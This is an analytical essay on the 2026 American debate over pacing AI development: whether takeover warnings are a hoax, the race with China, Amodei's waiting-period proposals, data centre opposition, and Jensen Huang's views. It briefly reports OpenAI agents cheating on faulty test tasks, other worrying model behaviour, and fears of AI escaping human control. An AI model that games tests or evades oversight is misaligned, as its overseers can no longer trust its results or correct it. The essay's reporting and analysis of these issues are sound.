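Racing to build AI also does not prove that a company doubts the danger. A company may sincerely want every developer to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone, because its rivals would carry on and it would lose its influence over the result. Amodei gives roughly this defence, writing that if Anthropic did not build the technology, authoritarian powers might end up holding it. The argument is convenient for a company with shares to sell, and it could be used to excuse almost anything. But people who believe in a danger often reason this way, so racing is weak evidence of whether Anthropic is sincere.

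### The replies to the charge

The timing and effect of the warnings also count against the theory that they are advertising. Amodei was already asking a US Senate committee for regulation in July 2023, more than three years before the essay. The Straits Times reported that when he and his rivals called for slower development, US technology shares fell on the next trading day because investors feared that spending on AI would slow. Anthropic's shares were not yet on the market, so the fall does not show how the essay affected its value, but frightening investors in the whole industry would be an odd way to prepare for a share sale.

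If the warnings are a hoax, the people behind it also include some who gained nothing by speaking. Coxon gave up a job at one of the most sought-after employers in the world. Even Huang, in the interview that Trump interrupted, said that Coxon had shown "great courage". Coxon also said that senior staff play down their fears in public. If that is right, AI companies have been misleading people by understating the danger, rather than exaggerating it as Trump alleged.

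Other warnings came from outside the companies. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has no AI model to sell, and Bengio is a university professor. AISI belongs to the British government, which is trying to attract AI companies and has no obvious interest in scaring people away from their products. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. METR does have some interest in raising concern, since an organisation that studies AI risk needs people to care about it. But it also says it was conscious that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators back, and that this affected its drafting and editing.

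Anthropic's acceptance of embedded evaluators is the best evidence of sincerity that the company itself has offered. A company that knew its warnings were false would have good reason to keep inspectors out, and these evaluators may publish what they find, including evidence that Anthropic has exaggerated. However, in its report on the incidents in its own tests, Anthropic described an agreement with METR that initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides consented. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR needed, but an inspection that continues only with the company's consent is a weaker test than one required by law.

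"Hoax" is false as a description of everyone who warns of an AI takeover. Too many people with conflicting interests hold the belief, and some have suffered for saying so. Anthropic's case is less clear, because commercial interest may well have influenced when its leaders spoke and which rules they asked for. That would be a reason to examine their proposals closely, but nobody has produced evidence that they privately think the danger is imaginary.

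## Trump's claim that a slowdown helps China

On the call, Trump named China among those who might gain from the pushback against AI, and some newspapers took him to mean that China was behind it. Many people who disagree with Trump about safety accept some version of the claim that China would benefit. The claim that China is behind the pushback is a separate accusation that needs its own evidence.

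### Whether China is behind the opposition

On the call, Trump gave no evidence that China was involved. The Straits Times and Stanciuc both quote his remark, and neither reports him giving any. The Straits Times used the words "China could not be happier" in the headline of another report, on Trump's attack on opponents of data centres. Like his remark on the call, those words are about who benefits.

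A foreign influence campaign usually leaves evidence, such as payments or networks of fake accounts. Investigators who found such evidence would still have to determine whether a government started the campaign or amplified it, because a government can help spread a post whose author is sincere and unaware of the help.

Amodei, at least, is unlikely to be acting on China's behalf. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) reports that Amodei wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China and told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". Shultz complains that Amodei is so hostile to China that he makes cooperation on safety harder.

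### The race argument

The claim that China would benefit depends on the race argument, which says that the United States must not slow down because China would then overtake it. Leavy credits Trump with sound instincts on this. The argument has four premises:

1. A slowdown would bind only American companies.
2. China is close enough to overtake them.
3. Being ahead in AI brings a large and lasting advantage.
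4. Losing the lead would be worse than the risks of going fast.

The conclusion depends on all four. Each is also a matter of degree, so the argument might rule out a two-year slowdown but not a two-month one.

Technology companies have an interest in this argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the industry has used the race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI is that "China wins global dominance". The argument can still be correct, but the industry's motive is a reason to check its premises, as Anthropic's motive is for its safety warnings.

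### Whether China would slow down too

Neither American law nor a promise between Anthropic and OpenAI binds Chinese companies. Two of the three steps in Amodei's September essay cover only companies in democratic countries. A Chinese company that waited because its American rivals were waiting would lose its best chance to catch up.

China might wait if its government had agreed to a limit. On the day of Trump's call, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing in the AI talks they were due to hold that month. The think tank hoped that agreeing on a definition of urgent safety concerns and sharing research would help both countries keep AI under human control while they competed.

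Trump hosted Chinese President Xi Jinping later in September. Afterwards, the United States announced a dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* by Axios (September 2026). Amodei welcomed the reporting channel in a footnote to his November essay.

The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) reported in *US,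 China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

None of these published results limits how fast either country develops AI. Two countries can report accidents to each other and keep humans in charge of their weapons without slowing AI development. The contacts do show that the rivals can agree on something, and that Trump, two months after the call, saw room for guardrails shared with China.

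A mutual slowdown would be much harder to verify, because someone would have to check how a company uses its own models in its own research, which outsiders cannot see. In September Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability* of any pacing commitments". By that reasoning, Chinese companies would need them too, or some equally intrusive substitute. Neither summit is known to have produced such an arrangement, so for now a slowdown would bind only American companies.

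Lifland favours an early American pause partly to change China's behaviour, by showing that Washington is serious about a deal. People who argue for racing treat that behaviour as fixed. Nobody knows whether Beijing would see a pause as an invitation to negotiate or as a chance to get ahead.

### How far behind China is

Most estimates of the gap compare closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leading closed models are American and the best open ones are Chinese, so the comparison roughly measures the gap between the countries.

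*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open and closed models on a broad index of AI ability. It measures an open model's lag as the time since the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. On 3 December the best open model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

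The figure depends on the day it is measured. The gap was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Raschka also gives release-day gaps for two earlier Chinese models, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3. Three releases are too few to establish a trend, but they don't suggest that China is falling further behind.

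The gap is wider in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports results from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched what the best closed models had scored six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated the estimate in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so timing may explain part of the difference from Raschka's figure. A country can also be closer to the frontier in one skill than in another.

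Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of tasks that models can complete. It also gives the best evidence that China could overtake. The length of tasks that open models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, although AI trends seldom hold for that long.

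All these figures measure the time between public releases, and Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The true American lead could be longer than three months if American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, and shorter if the reverse is true. When OpenAI held back its Astra model in September to strengthen the safeguards, for example, the delay could shrink the measured gap without any decline in OpenAI's technical ability.

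The choice of benchmark also matters. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so measuring all past models with a single set of them is a mistake. Raschka chose an index designed for comparisons over time, which reduces the problem.

Catching up is also different from overtaking. In July Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, is a cheap way to approach a leader, but a company that overtakes has nobody ahead to copy and needs its own ideas and a great deal of computing power.

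China has much less computing power than the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. In a paper on how the competition might look in 2028, Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and says the main task for democracies is to avoid "squandering our advantage". On these figures, China could well pass an American industry that paused for half a year, but it would have more trouble staying ahead once the Americans resumed work.

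### A waiting period and a three-month lead

How much a slowdown costs depends on its design, and Amodei gave more detail in his November essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, or even an internal training run, that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.
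- Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators.
- After building a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company waits before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait is perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency can lengthen it substantially.
- The government can hold back models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

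Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than rely on capability thresholds. A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published its own proposals, which call for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that the proposals include neither a waiting period nor a role for government.

The waiting period is the easiest of Amodei's proposals to compare with the American lead over China. Suppose that lead is 90 days and that a wait delays all later American progress by its full length. If China keeps its pace, a 60-day wait cuts the lead to 30 days and a 90-day wait eliminates it. A second 90-day wait would put the Americans 90 days behind.

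Now suppose the follower depends partly on American releases, because it distils them or copies ideas that they reveal. Let *d* be the share of its progress that depends on them. When the leader loses a day, the follower loses *d* of a day, so a lead of *L* days shrinks after a wait of *W* days to

*L* − (1 − *d*) × *W*.

| Share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader | Lead left after a 60-day wait | Lead left after a 90-day wait |
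|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 0 days |
| Half | 60 days | 45 days |
| All | 90 days | 90 days |

Nobody has measured *d*. *America First*, a newsletter article, suggests that American companies might be able to slow down together and keep their lead because foreign models follow theirs. It acknowledges that this is speculation and proposes that researchers measure how much of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models.

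Amodei's rule also has a gap that could make dependence on American models less reassuring. It restricts a company's use of its new model in research but does not by itself stop the company from selling access to it. A Chinese company with access could use the model in its own research during the weeks when the American company could not. The rule would therefore work better with strict control over who can use the model.

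A wait would not stop all progress, though, because researchers could keep working with older models. Lifland's group modelled a 60- to 90-day wait after every model improvement, beginning in January 2027. In the median result, this delays full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If the US lead would otherwise have stayed at three months and China did not slow down, the United States would still be a month ahead at the first milestone but two weeks to two months behind at the second. Lifland stresses that the ranges around these medians are wide.

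Anthropic's own 14-day wait is much shorter, although Amodei said it could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In Lifland's model, a 14-day wait that continued throughout the period would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, well within a three-month lead. Anthropic also put off a pretraining run by six weeks. In the model, that delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. As long as Anthropic waits alone, OpenAI and Google are the companies most likely to gain, and they are much closer to it than China is.

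### What a lead is worth

Three months matter only if being ahead gives a lasting advantage. Amodei believes it could. In the September essay he agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", and said it could allow China to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Recursive self-improvement is the best reason to think a small lead might become a large one. If AI speeds up building better AI, whoever reaches that point first may pull further ahead every month.

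Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says the link between a better model and military domination is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what the leader is better at, by how much, and for how long. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. Drones also need minerals, factories and trained soldiers, and a higher benchmark score doesn't supply any of these. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, such as when one country can carry out cyberattacks that the other can't detect or recover from.

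A lead also doesn't stop the follower from doing damage. Bogaart and her colleagues report that GLM-5.3, the open model six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It developed the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

Pursuing an overwhelming lead can itself be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that treating AI as a contest with a single winner raises the risk of conflict between the United States and China.

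Even if a lead is valuable, the case against a slowdown holds only if losing that lead would be worse than the risks of going fast. For Trump this follows almost automatically, since speed carries little risk if an AI takeover is a hoax. Anyone who thinks a takeover is possible has to weigh that risk against the harm of Chinese dominance. Chinese dominance might be terrible and last for decades, but a takeover would by definition be permanent and would also harm the country that won the race.

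Amodei replies that a Chinese lead would bring both dangers, because Chinese projects would run the "alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Shultz objects that Amodei gives no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI, and adds that American companies are not preventing the risks very carefully. OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models.

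Amodei's point would be stronger if American companies were clearly more careful than Chinese ones. A careful leader can use its lead to do safety work that a company that has fallen behind has no time for. But the leader must slow down at some point to do this, and Trump was promising to resist a slowdown. If recursive self-improvement makes a lead last, the dilemma is worse, because Amodei fears that the same process could take AI beyond people's ability to control it.

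### Amodei's answer to the race argument

Amodei accepts most of the race argument, so he would let democracies slow down only as much as their lead allows. In November he again rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

His plan is therefore to lengthen the lead and then use some of it to slow down. Besides export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, he wants a crackdown on unauthorised distillation and stronger security at AI companies to prevent theft of their models. Meanwhile, the United States would seek whatever agreements with China it could verify. Shultz replies that distillation is a commercial problem presented as a threat to national security, and that this approach inflames relations with the country whose cooperation matters most. But the approach could also make China more willing to negotiate, since a country that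 expects to lose a race has more reason to agree to limit it.

The race argument is a poor objection to short waits. The United States would keep its lead after a 14-day wait on any current estimate, and even a single 90-day wait would leave it at least three months ahead in cybersecurity. The argument is much stronger against the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain. A lead of three months, or even seven, is too short to allow a one-year delay if China keeps its pace. To get that much time, the United States would need a far longer lead than public estimates indicate, or China's agreement to slow down as well.

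## Data centres and Trump's comparison with oil

On the call, Trump treated two separate disputes as a single campaign against AI, moving within a few sentences from robots taking over the world to US states that refuse building permits. AI companies and their critics were arguing about whether to slow the improvement of models, and states and towns about whether to let companies build data centres on their land.

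### Slowing models and blocking data centres

Wanting to pace AI development and opposing data centres are separate positions. Amodei wants pacing, but he also wants the United States to keep its lead in computing power, which requires data centres. A homeowner in Ohio may vote against a data centre because of the noise and still look forward to new chatbots. Most of the local complaints would also apply to a data centre that stored bank records or films.

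Trump had written earlier that day that the two groups were the same people, which is true of some of them. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, writes that concern about the environment and quality of life near data centres "converged with a broader AI backlash". But people can campaign together for different reasons, and evidence about water supplies has no bearing on whether AI could escape human control.

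The disputes are connected through computing power. Developers improve models partly by training them on more chips, and the chips need buildings and electricity. If the whole country stopped building data centres, progress would eventually slow, but a ban in one town mostly moves the project to another.

Even a national ban would be a clumsy way to pace AI. Data centres also run finished models for users, so a company short of chips could protect its research by serving fewer customers. The ban also would not require the company to do more safety work. Pacing need not leave data centres idle, since a company that holds back a new model can use the chips to run its older ones. Lifland's proposed cap on the computing power used for AI research, for example, would limit what companies do with their chips but not how many they own.

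### Trump's claims about wealth

Trump said on the call that data centres make people and states wealthy, that states that refuse permits lose out, and that "it" is "the oil of the next 20, 25 years". He had made the second point more harshly two weeks earlier, on 31 August, when he said that opponents of data centres would end up "backwards and poor", according to The New Indian Express' *Trump attacks AI data centre critics* (2026).

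When Trump compared "it" with oil, he probably meant data centres, not AI. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Başkanı Trump*, a Turkish report based on CBS News, says that immediately before the comparison he said data centres are great and make people rich. In its translation, he then calls "it" much bigger than the internet and AI, which would make no sense if "it" were AI.

### The opposition in 2026

On 14 July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first statewide moratorium on very large data centres, to last up to a year while the state writes rules to protect the environment and the grid, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that it applies to projects needing more than 50 megawatts, roughly what 40,000 American homes use on average. Requests to connect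 large projects, including data centres, to the state's grid totalled more than 12,000 megawatts. Maine's legislators had approved a moratorium earlier, but the governor vetoed it.

Texas is harder to fit into Trump's account of political enemies, because its governor, Greg Abbott, is a Republican and the state produces more oil than any other. On 4 August Abbott paused approvals of new data centres until officials had audited the planned projects. He said surging demand could make the electricity supply unreliable, according to KSL's *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit*. Jones (2026) reports in *Texas Gov. Abbott defends data center pause* that Trump called the pause an economic mistake and that Abbott defended it by citing the grid and water.

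The August order could delay about 300 large data centres but left out many other projects, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). A week after Trump's call to Huang, Abbott went further and told the state's environmental regulator to pause all data centre permits until the grid operator and the agencies for utilities and water had the information they needed (Hawkins, 2026, *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*). The grid operator expected to finish its audit by December, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Rains (2026) reports in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* that the regulator was already reviewing permits again by 18 November.

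Most of the resistance was local. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by early August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centre construction. State legislators were also losing interest in attracting the industry. Bernard, who tracks bills for an environmental justice group, found that about 11% of the 2026 bills offered new or larger incentives for data centres, down from 32% of those collected the year before.

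On 3 November, 41 local measures concerning data centres were on ballots in 10 states, 21 of them in Ohio. Voters chose restrictions or bans in all but one contest, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Granville, Urbana and three other Ohio communities banned data centres outright, and four more banned those using over 25 megawatts. These communities do not represent the country as a whole, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where a project has caused a dispute. Some of the votes were also only advisory.

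Voters complained about data centres' demand for water and electricity, their use of land, and the noise of their cooling systems and generators. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that they also wanted local control.

National polls point the same way. In a Gallup poll, seven in 10 Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48% of all Americans opposed one strongly, according to Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. The Pew Research Center surveyed 10,548 US adults between 20 July and 9 August and compared their answers with those from January. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, reports the share who thought data centres were "mostly bad" for each of five things:

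| Mostly bad for | January 2026 | August 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 points |
| Household energy bills | 38% | 50% | 12 points |
| The lives of people nearby | 30% | 49% | 19 points |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 points |
| Tax revenue in the area | 12% | 21% | 9 points |

Only about a fifth thought data centres were bad for tax revenue, so Trump's point that they bring in money doesn't address what bothers most people. Kennedy also notes that many Americans were unsure about or unfamiliar with data centres, so these opinions could still change.

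### Tax revenue in Loudoun County and Virginia

Loudoun County, outside Washington, has the largest concentration of data centres in the world and is the best example in support of Trump's claim. The county expected nearly $900 million in taxes from them in the 2025 fiscal year, or about $2,000 for each resident. Data centres need few public services such as schools, and the money has allowed the county to cut its property tax rate.

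Few places benefit as much from data centres. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), found that data centres supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in the five localities with relatively mature markets. That share depends heavily on how many data centres a locality has and how it taxes the equipment inside them.

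The state government's accounts look quite different from Loudoun's. Virginia exempts qualifying data centres from sales tax on their computers and other equipment, which saved companies about $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to JLARC. Without the exemption, Virginia would not have collected all of that money, because some companies would have built in other states. But when many states offer similar exemptions, competition between them shifts much of the gain each hoped for to the companies.

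Jobs add less than the size of the buildings suggests. JLARC describes a typical data centre of 250,000 square feet, which takes 12 to 18 months to build:

- **Construction.** About 1,500 people work on the site at the busiest point.
- **Operation.** About 50 people work there full-time afterwards, roughly half of them contractors.

Thirty finished data centres would therefore employ as many people as one does at the height of construction. JLARC estimated that the industry supported 74,000 jobs in Virginia, but most of the economic benefit came from construction. A region keeps those construction jobs only if companies keep building, and many residents want the building to stop.

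On 18 September, four days after Trump's call, DCD reported that Loudoun County's board had voted to pause new applications for data centres. Even a county that has grown rich from data centres can decide that it has enough. The vote doesn't show that Loudoun's earlier decisions were mistaken, because a county that already receives the revenue can afford to turn down more of it.

### Electricity bills

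A data centre may raise electricity bills even for residents who don't work there or benefit from the taxes it pays, depending on how much spare capacity the grid has and who pays to expand it.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so it has to recover 10 cents of those costs on each kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours.

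- If existing power plants and lines can supply it, the same costs are spread over more sales and fall to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.
- If the utility must spend another $50 million a year on new plants and lines and charges everyone equally, they rise to 12 cents.
- If the data centre pays the whole extra $50 million, everyone else pays 8 cents.

There is evidence for both a fall and a rise in electricity prices. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that inflation-adjusted prices generally fell in the states where electricity demand grew most between 2019 and 2024. In North Dakota, demand grew by nearly 40% and prices fell. But much of that period came before the largest AI data centres, when many grids still had spare capacity.

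The problem is worse on the grid run by PJM, which serves all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. Its independent market monitor calculated in 2025 that existing and expected data centres had added about $9.3 billion to the cost of one year's auction. Scarcity raises the price paid to every plant, including old ones, so households can pay more even when a data centre pays for its own connection. At least 29 of November's 41 ballot measures were in three of those states, Ohio, Illinois and New Jersey.

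In Virginia, which is also in PJM, JLARC found that data centres were paying their share of costs in 2024, but it expected their growth to add $14 to $37 a month ($168 to $444 a year) to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation. Lower property taxes may make up for this in Loudoun, but households in Virginia counties without data centres would pay the higher bills and get none of the local revenue.

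Trump accepted part of this complaint within weeks. In early October he backed measures to stop data centres from raising household electricity costs, but warned that the centres would go to China if the United States rejected them, according to IANS's *Trump* (2026). New York has similar plans, which include making developers contribute to grid upgrades and reconsidering their tax incentives, according to Data Center Watch. A state that can refuse permits can more easily demand such payments, so refusing for a while may leave it richer than approving everything at once.

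A state that permanently bans data centres gives up the tax revenue from them, but a state that pauses them for a few months, as in Texas, loses little unless developers leave in the meantime. They can't easily leave if other states are short of power too.

### How far data centres resemble oil

Many industries use both oil and computing power, and governments worry about depending on rivals for either. Both also bring a rush of well-paid construction work to places that then have to live with the noise and the demands on water. Trump may be right if he meant that computing power will matter to the economy of the 2040s as oil did to the twentieth-century economy.

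The comparison is much weaker as a claim about who gets rich. In the United States, the land above an oil deposit often belongs to a private person, who commonly receives between an eighth and a quarter of the value of the oil a company pumps out. States also tax production. Alaska has saved part of its oil revenue in a public fund since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend from it. The owner of the land under a data centre usually gets a sale price or rent, but no share of the earnings from the computers. Those earnings go to the company that owns or leases the computers, and much of the construction budget goes to chipmakers, above all Nvidia.

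Oil also can't move to another state. Texas can tax its oil because a company that wants it has to drill there. A company planning a data centre can compare offers from several states, which is why so many states waive sales tax to attract one. This difference helps Trump's argument about permits in one respect, because a state that turns away a data centre isn't left with a resource it can use later, whereas a state that refuses drilling still has the oil and can allow drilling in 20 years.

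What it turned away, however, would have lost its value quickly. Large technology companies generally write off their servers over five or six years, and some investors think AI chips become outdated sooner. An oil well can decline quickly too, and a shale well often loses more than half its output in the first year, but the oil still underground doesn't become obsolete. Over Trump's "20, 25 years", a data centre would need about four sets of computers. The building and its grid connection last longer, but a county that taxes the computers at their current value, as Loudoun does, will lose revenue unless the owner keeps replacing them.

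## Huang's position and Nvidia's financial stake

Nvidia earns money when companies fill data centres with computers or replace them, so Jensen Huang had an obvious interest in the argument about slowing down. He also had his own views, which were more careful than Trump's, and had explained most of them to the audience before the president called.

### What Huang told the hosts

Huxiu's *黄仁勋最新Allin现场对话录，揭秘 AI 时代的权力图谱与生存法则* (2026), a partial transcript of the interview in Chinese translation, shows that the hosts began with Amodei's essay. Before Trump called, Huang had already praised Jacob Coxon and told companies when to slow down, so he wasn't softening Trump's remarks.

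Huang responded to Coxon's complaint about Anthropic by saying that organisations should take whistleblowers seriously, and he credited Coxon with "great courage". But he did not accept Coxon's forecast, saying that a forecast is not scientific just because a scientist made it. He guessed that Coxon might have seen the awkward stage when a laboratory turns from research to engineering, though he admitted that only Coxon knew.

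Huang said pausing and pacing were voluntary steps. Scribner quotes him as saying a company should take them "if they feel that their company is out of control". He also supported independent evaluators, whom he compared to financial auditors.

One of the hosts, Chamath Palihapitiya, said his mother had phoned to ask about the end of civilisation and he hadn't known how to explain a 10% risk of extinction. Huang answered that the number was made up and that publishing it was irresponsible. He then listed earlier predictions that he said had failed:

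- AI would replace radiologists within five years.
- AI would write 90% of code within six to 12 months.
- Half of entry-level jobs would soon disappear.

Huang is right about radiologists, who are still in demand. The forecast about code is a weaker example because, although it missed its date, Infobae (October 2026) reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* that AI had reached the predicted level at one leading company. Forecasters who were too early about code may also be early rather than wrong about something worse. Huang's list doesn't show how often forecasters were right, because he is a critic and chose examples of their failures.

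Huang also defended recursive self-improvement, according to Wallstreetcn's *黄仁勋发声* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. He described it as a set of reasonable engineering ideas and said some people had turned the term into a weapon. He argued that a company could use the method internally as long as it tested the product before release.

According to the same report, Huang said after the call that Trump had seen through the "hoax". This may be a loose translation of what he told Trump on the phone: "saw through all of that". Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, writes that Huang did not adopt the word "hoax".

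### His other statements in 2026

Huang had been making parts of this case all year. In March he told the technology newsletter Stratechery that sincerely warning people was different from using rhetoric to scare them. He also said he was surprised by how much influence "doomers" had in Washington, and that he suspected alarm helped some of them raise money or achieve regulatory capture (*An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, 2026).

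In June, Huang accepted that AI needed some government regulation and safety standards, according to Fortune (2026). He compared AI to the car, which people portrayed as a killer of children until pavements, crossings and new habits made the streets safer. The comparison also supports his critics, because governments introduced speed limits as well.

By July, Huang was calling the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense". Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) reports that he thought scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. At the Goldman Sachs conference the week before the summit, he suggested that alarm about AI and cybersecurity created demand, asking, "Who doesn't want their market to be hysterical about their product?"

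Huang's tone hardened after the summit. On 18 September, CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026) quoted him as wanting AI developed "as fast as we can". He also said there was zero chance that AI would end the world by 2030. Dina contrasts these remarks with his earlier advice about pacing and dates that advice to August, but Huang gave it on stage only four days before the CBS report.

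Huang's answer of zero to CBS is a stronger claim than "not grounded in science", which is about the evidence rather than the odds, but it covers only about three years. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% or less, so Huang was not far from the experts for that period. His answer did not address the rest of the century, and the same experts gave much higher figures for later in the century.

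Around 20 September, CNBC reported that Huang had called for existing laws to be enforced. He expanded on this in an interview with the New York Times podcast host Ezra Klein, published on 23 September, saying that companies that release unsafe products already face civil and possibly criminal liability. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) also quotes his answer to laboratories that say they cannot contain their own experiments: "we have to shut the labs down".

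The table compares his view with Trump's, as both men expressed them in September.

| | Trump | Huang |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | "A hoax" | No scientific basis for the predictions; no chance that the world ends by 2030 |
| People who warn of it | Part of a "sick conspiracy" | Coxon was brave, but frightening the public is irresponsible |
| Slowing down | Be "prudent", but do not stop the industry | Each company should pace itself or pause if it is out of control |
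| Safeguards | A strong and smart president | Outside auditors, liability and, in the worst case, closing laboratories |
| China | May gain from the opposition to AI | Should work with the United States on AI safety |

Huang's remark about China comes from the Klein interview. *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that he argued unsafe AI in either country would harm everyone. The largest difference is over safeguards. Huang wanted outsiders to check AI companies and courts to punish careless ones, which would make little sense if every warning were a hoax.

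### The false choice between speed and safety

Huang told the All-In audience that the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. According to Wallstreetcn, he gave his reasons more fully to Klein, saying that an unsafe technology is not an advanced one, so safety, alignment and evaluation are all part of progress in AI.

This is often true. A model that does what its user asks is both safer and easier to sell. If OpenAI had repaired the faulty tasks in its July test, its agents would have had one less reason to cheat, and the company would have learned more about what the agents could do. Preventing trouble can also save time. Officials took Anthropic's best models off the market for about three weeks in the summer. If an extra week of testing had avoided the ban, it would have saved the company about two weeks.

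Safety work and speed compete when both need the same chips, staff or time. OpenAI could not both release Astra on its original date and spend longer on the safeguards. Huang's figures give a larger example. He said Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification (checking that a design works) and 20% into design. He said most AI laboratories put 80% into capability, and he expects that ratio to flip.

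Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of computing power and uses 80 to improve its models and 20 to evaluate them.

- If it flips the ratio and buys nothing more, the computing power for improving models falls from 80 units to 20. That would be a severe slowdown.
- If it keeps the 80 units and increases evaluation tenfold, to 200, it needs 280 units in all. About 71% then goes to evaluation, close to Huang's ratio, and the work on capability does not slow.

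Huang told Klein that the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold. If it does, the choice is a false one, but the laboratory has to buy 2.8 times as much computing power, probably from Nvidia. A laboratory that can't get or afford the chips still has to choose.

More chips also don't help when safety researchers need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, as they often do. AISI ran its hacking test in July and was still publishing explanations of the models' behaviour in October, after Anthropic had released a newer model. If AI speeds up building models more than studying them, as Amodei fears, safety research will fall further behind even at a well-funded laboratory.

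Nvidia is also an imperfect model for AI companies. A chipmaker has to find most faults before manufacture because it can't change the circuits in a chip it has sold. In 1994, a fault in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor led to a $475 million charge. A software company can release a product, wait for complaints and then release a fix, so it has less commercial reason to copy Nvidia's ratio.

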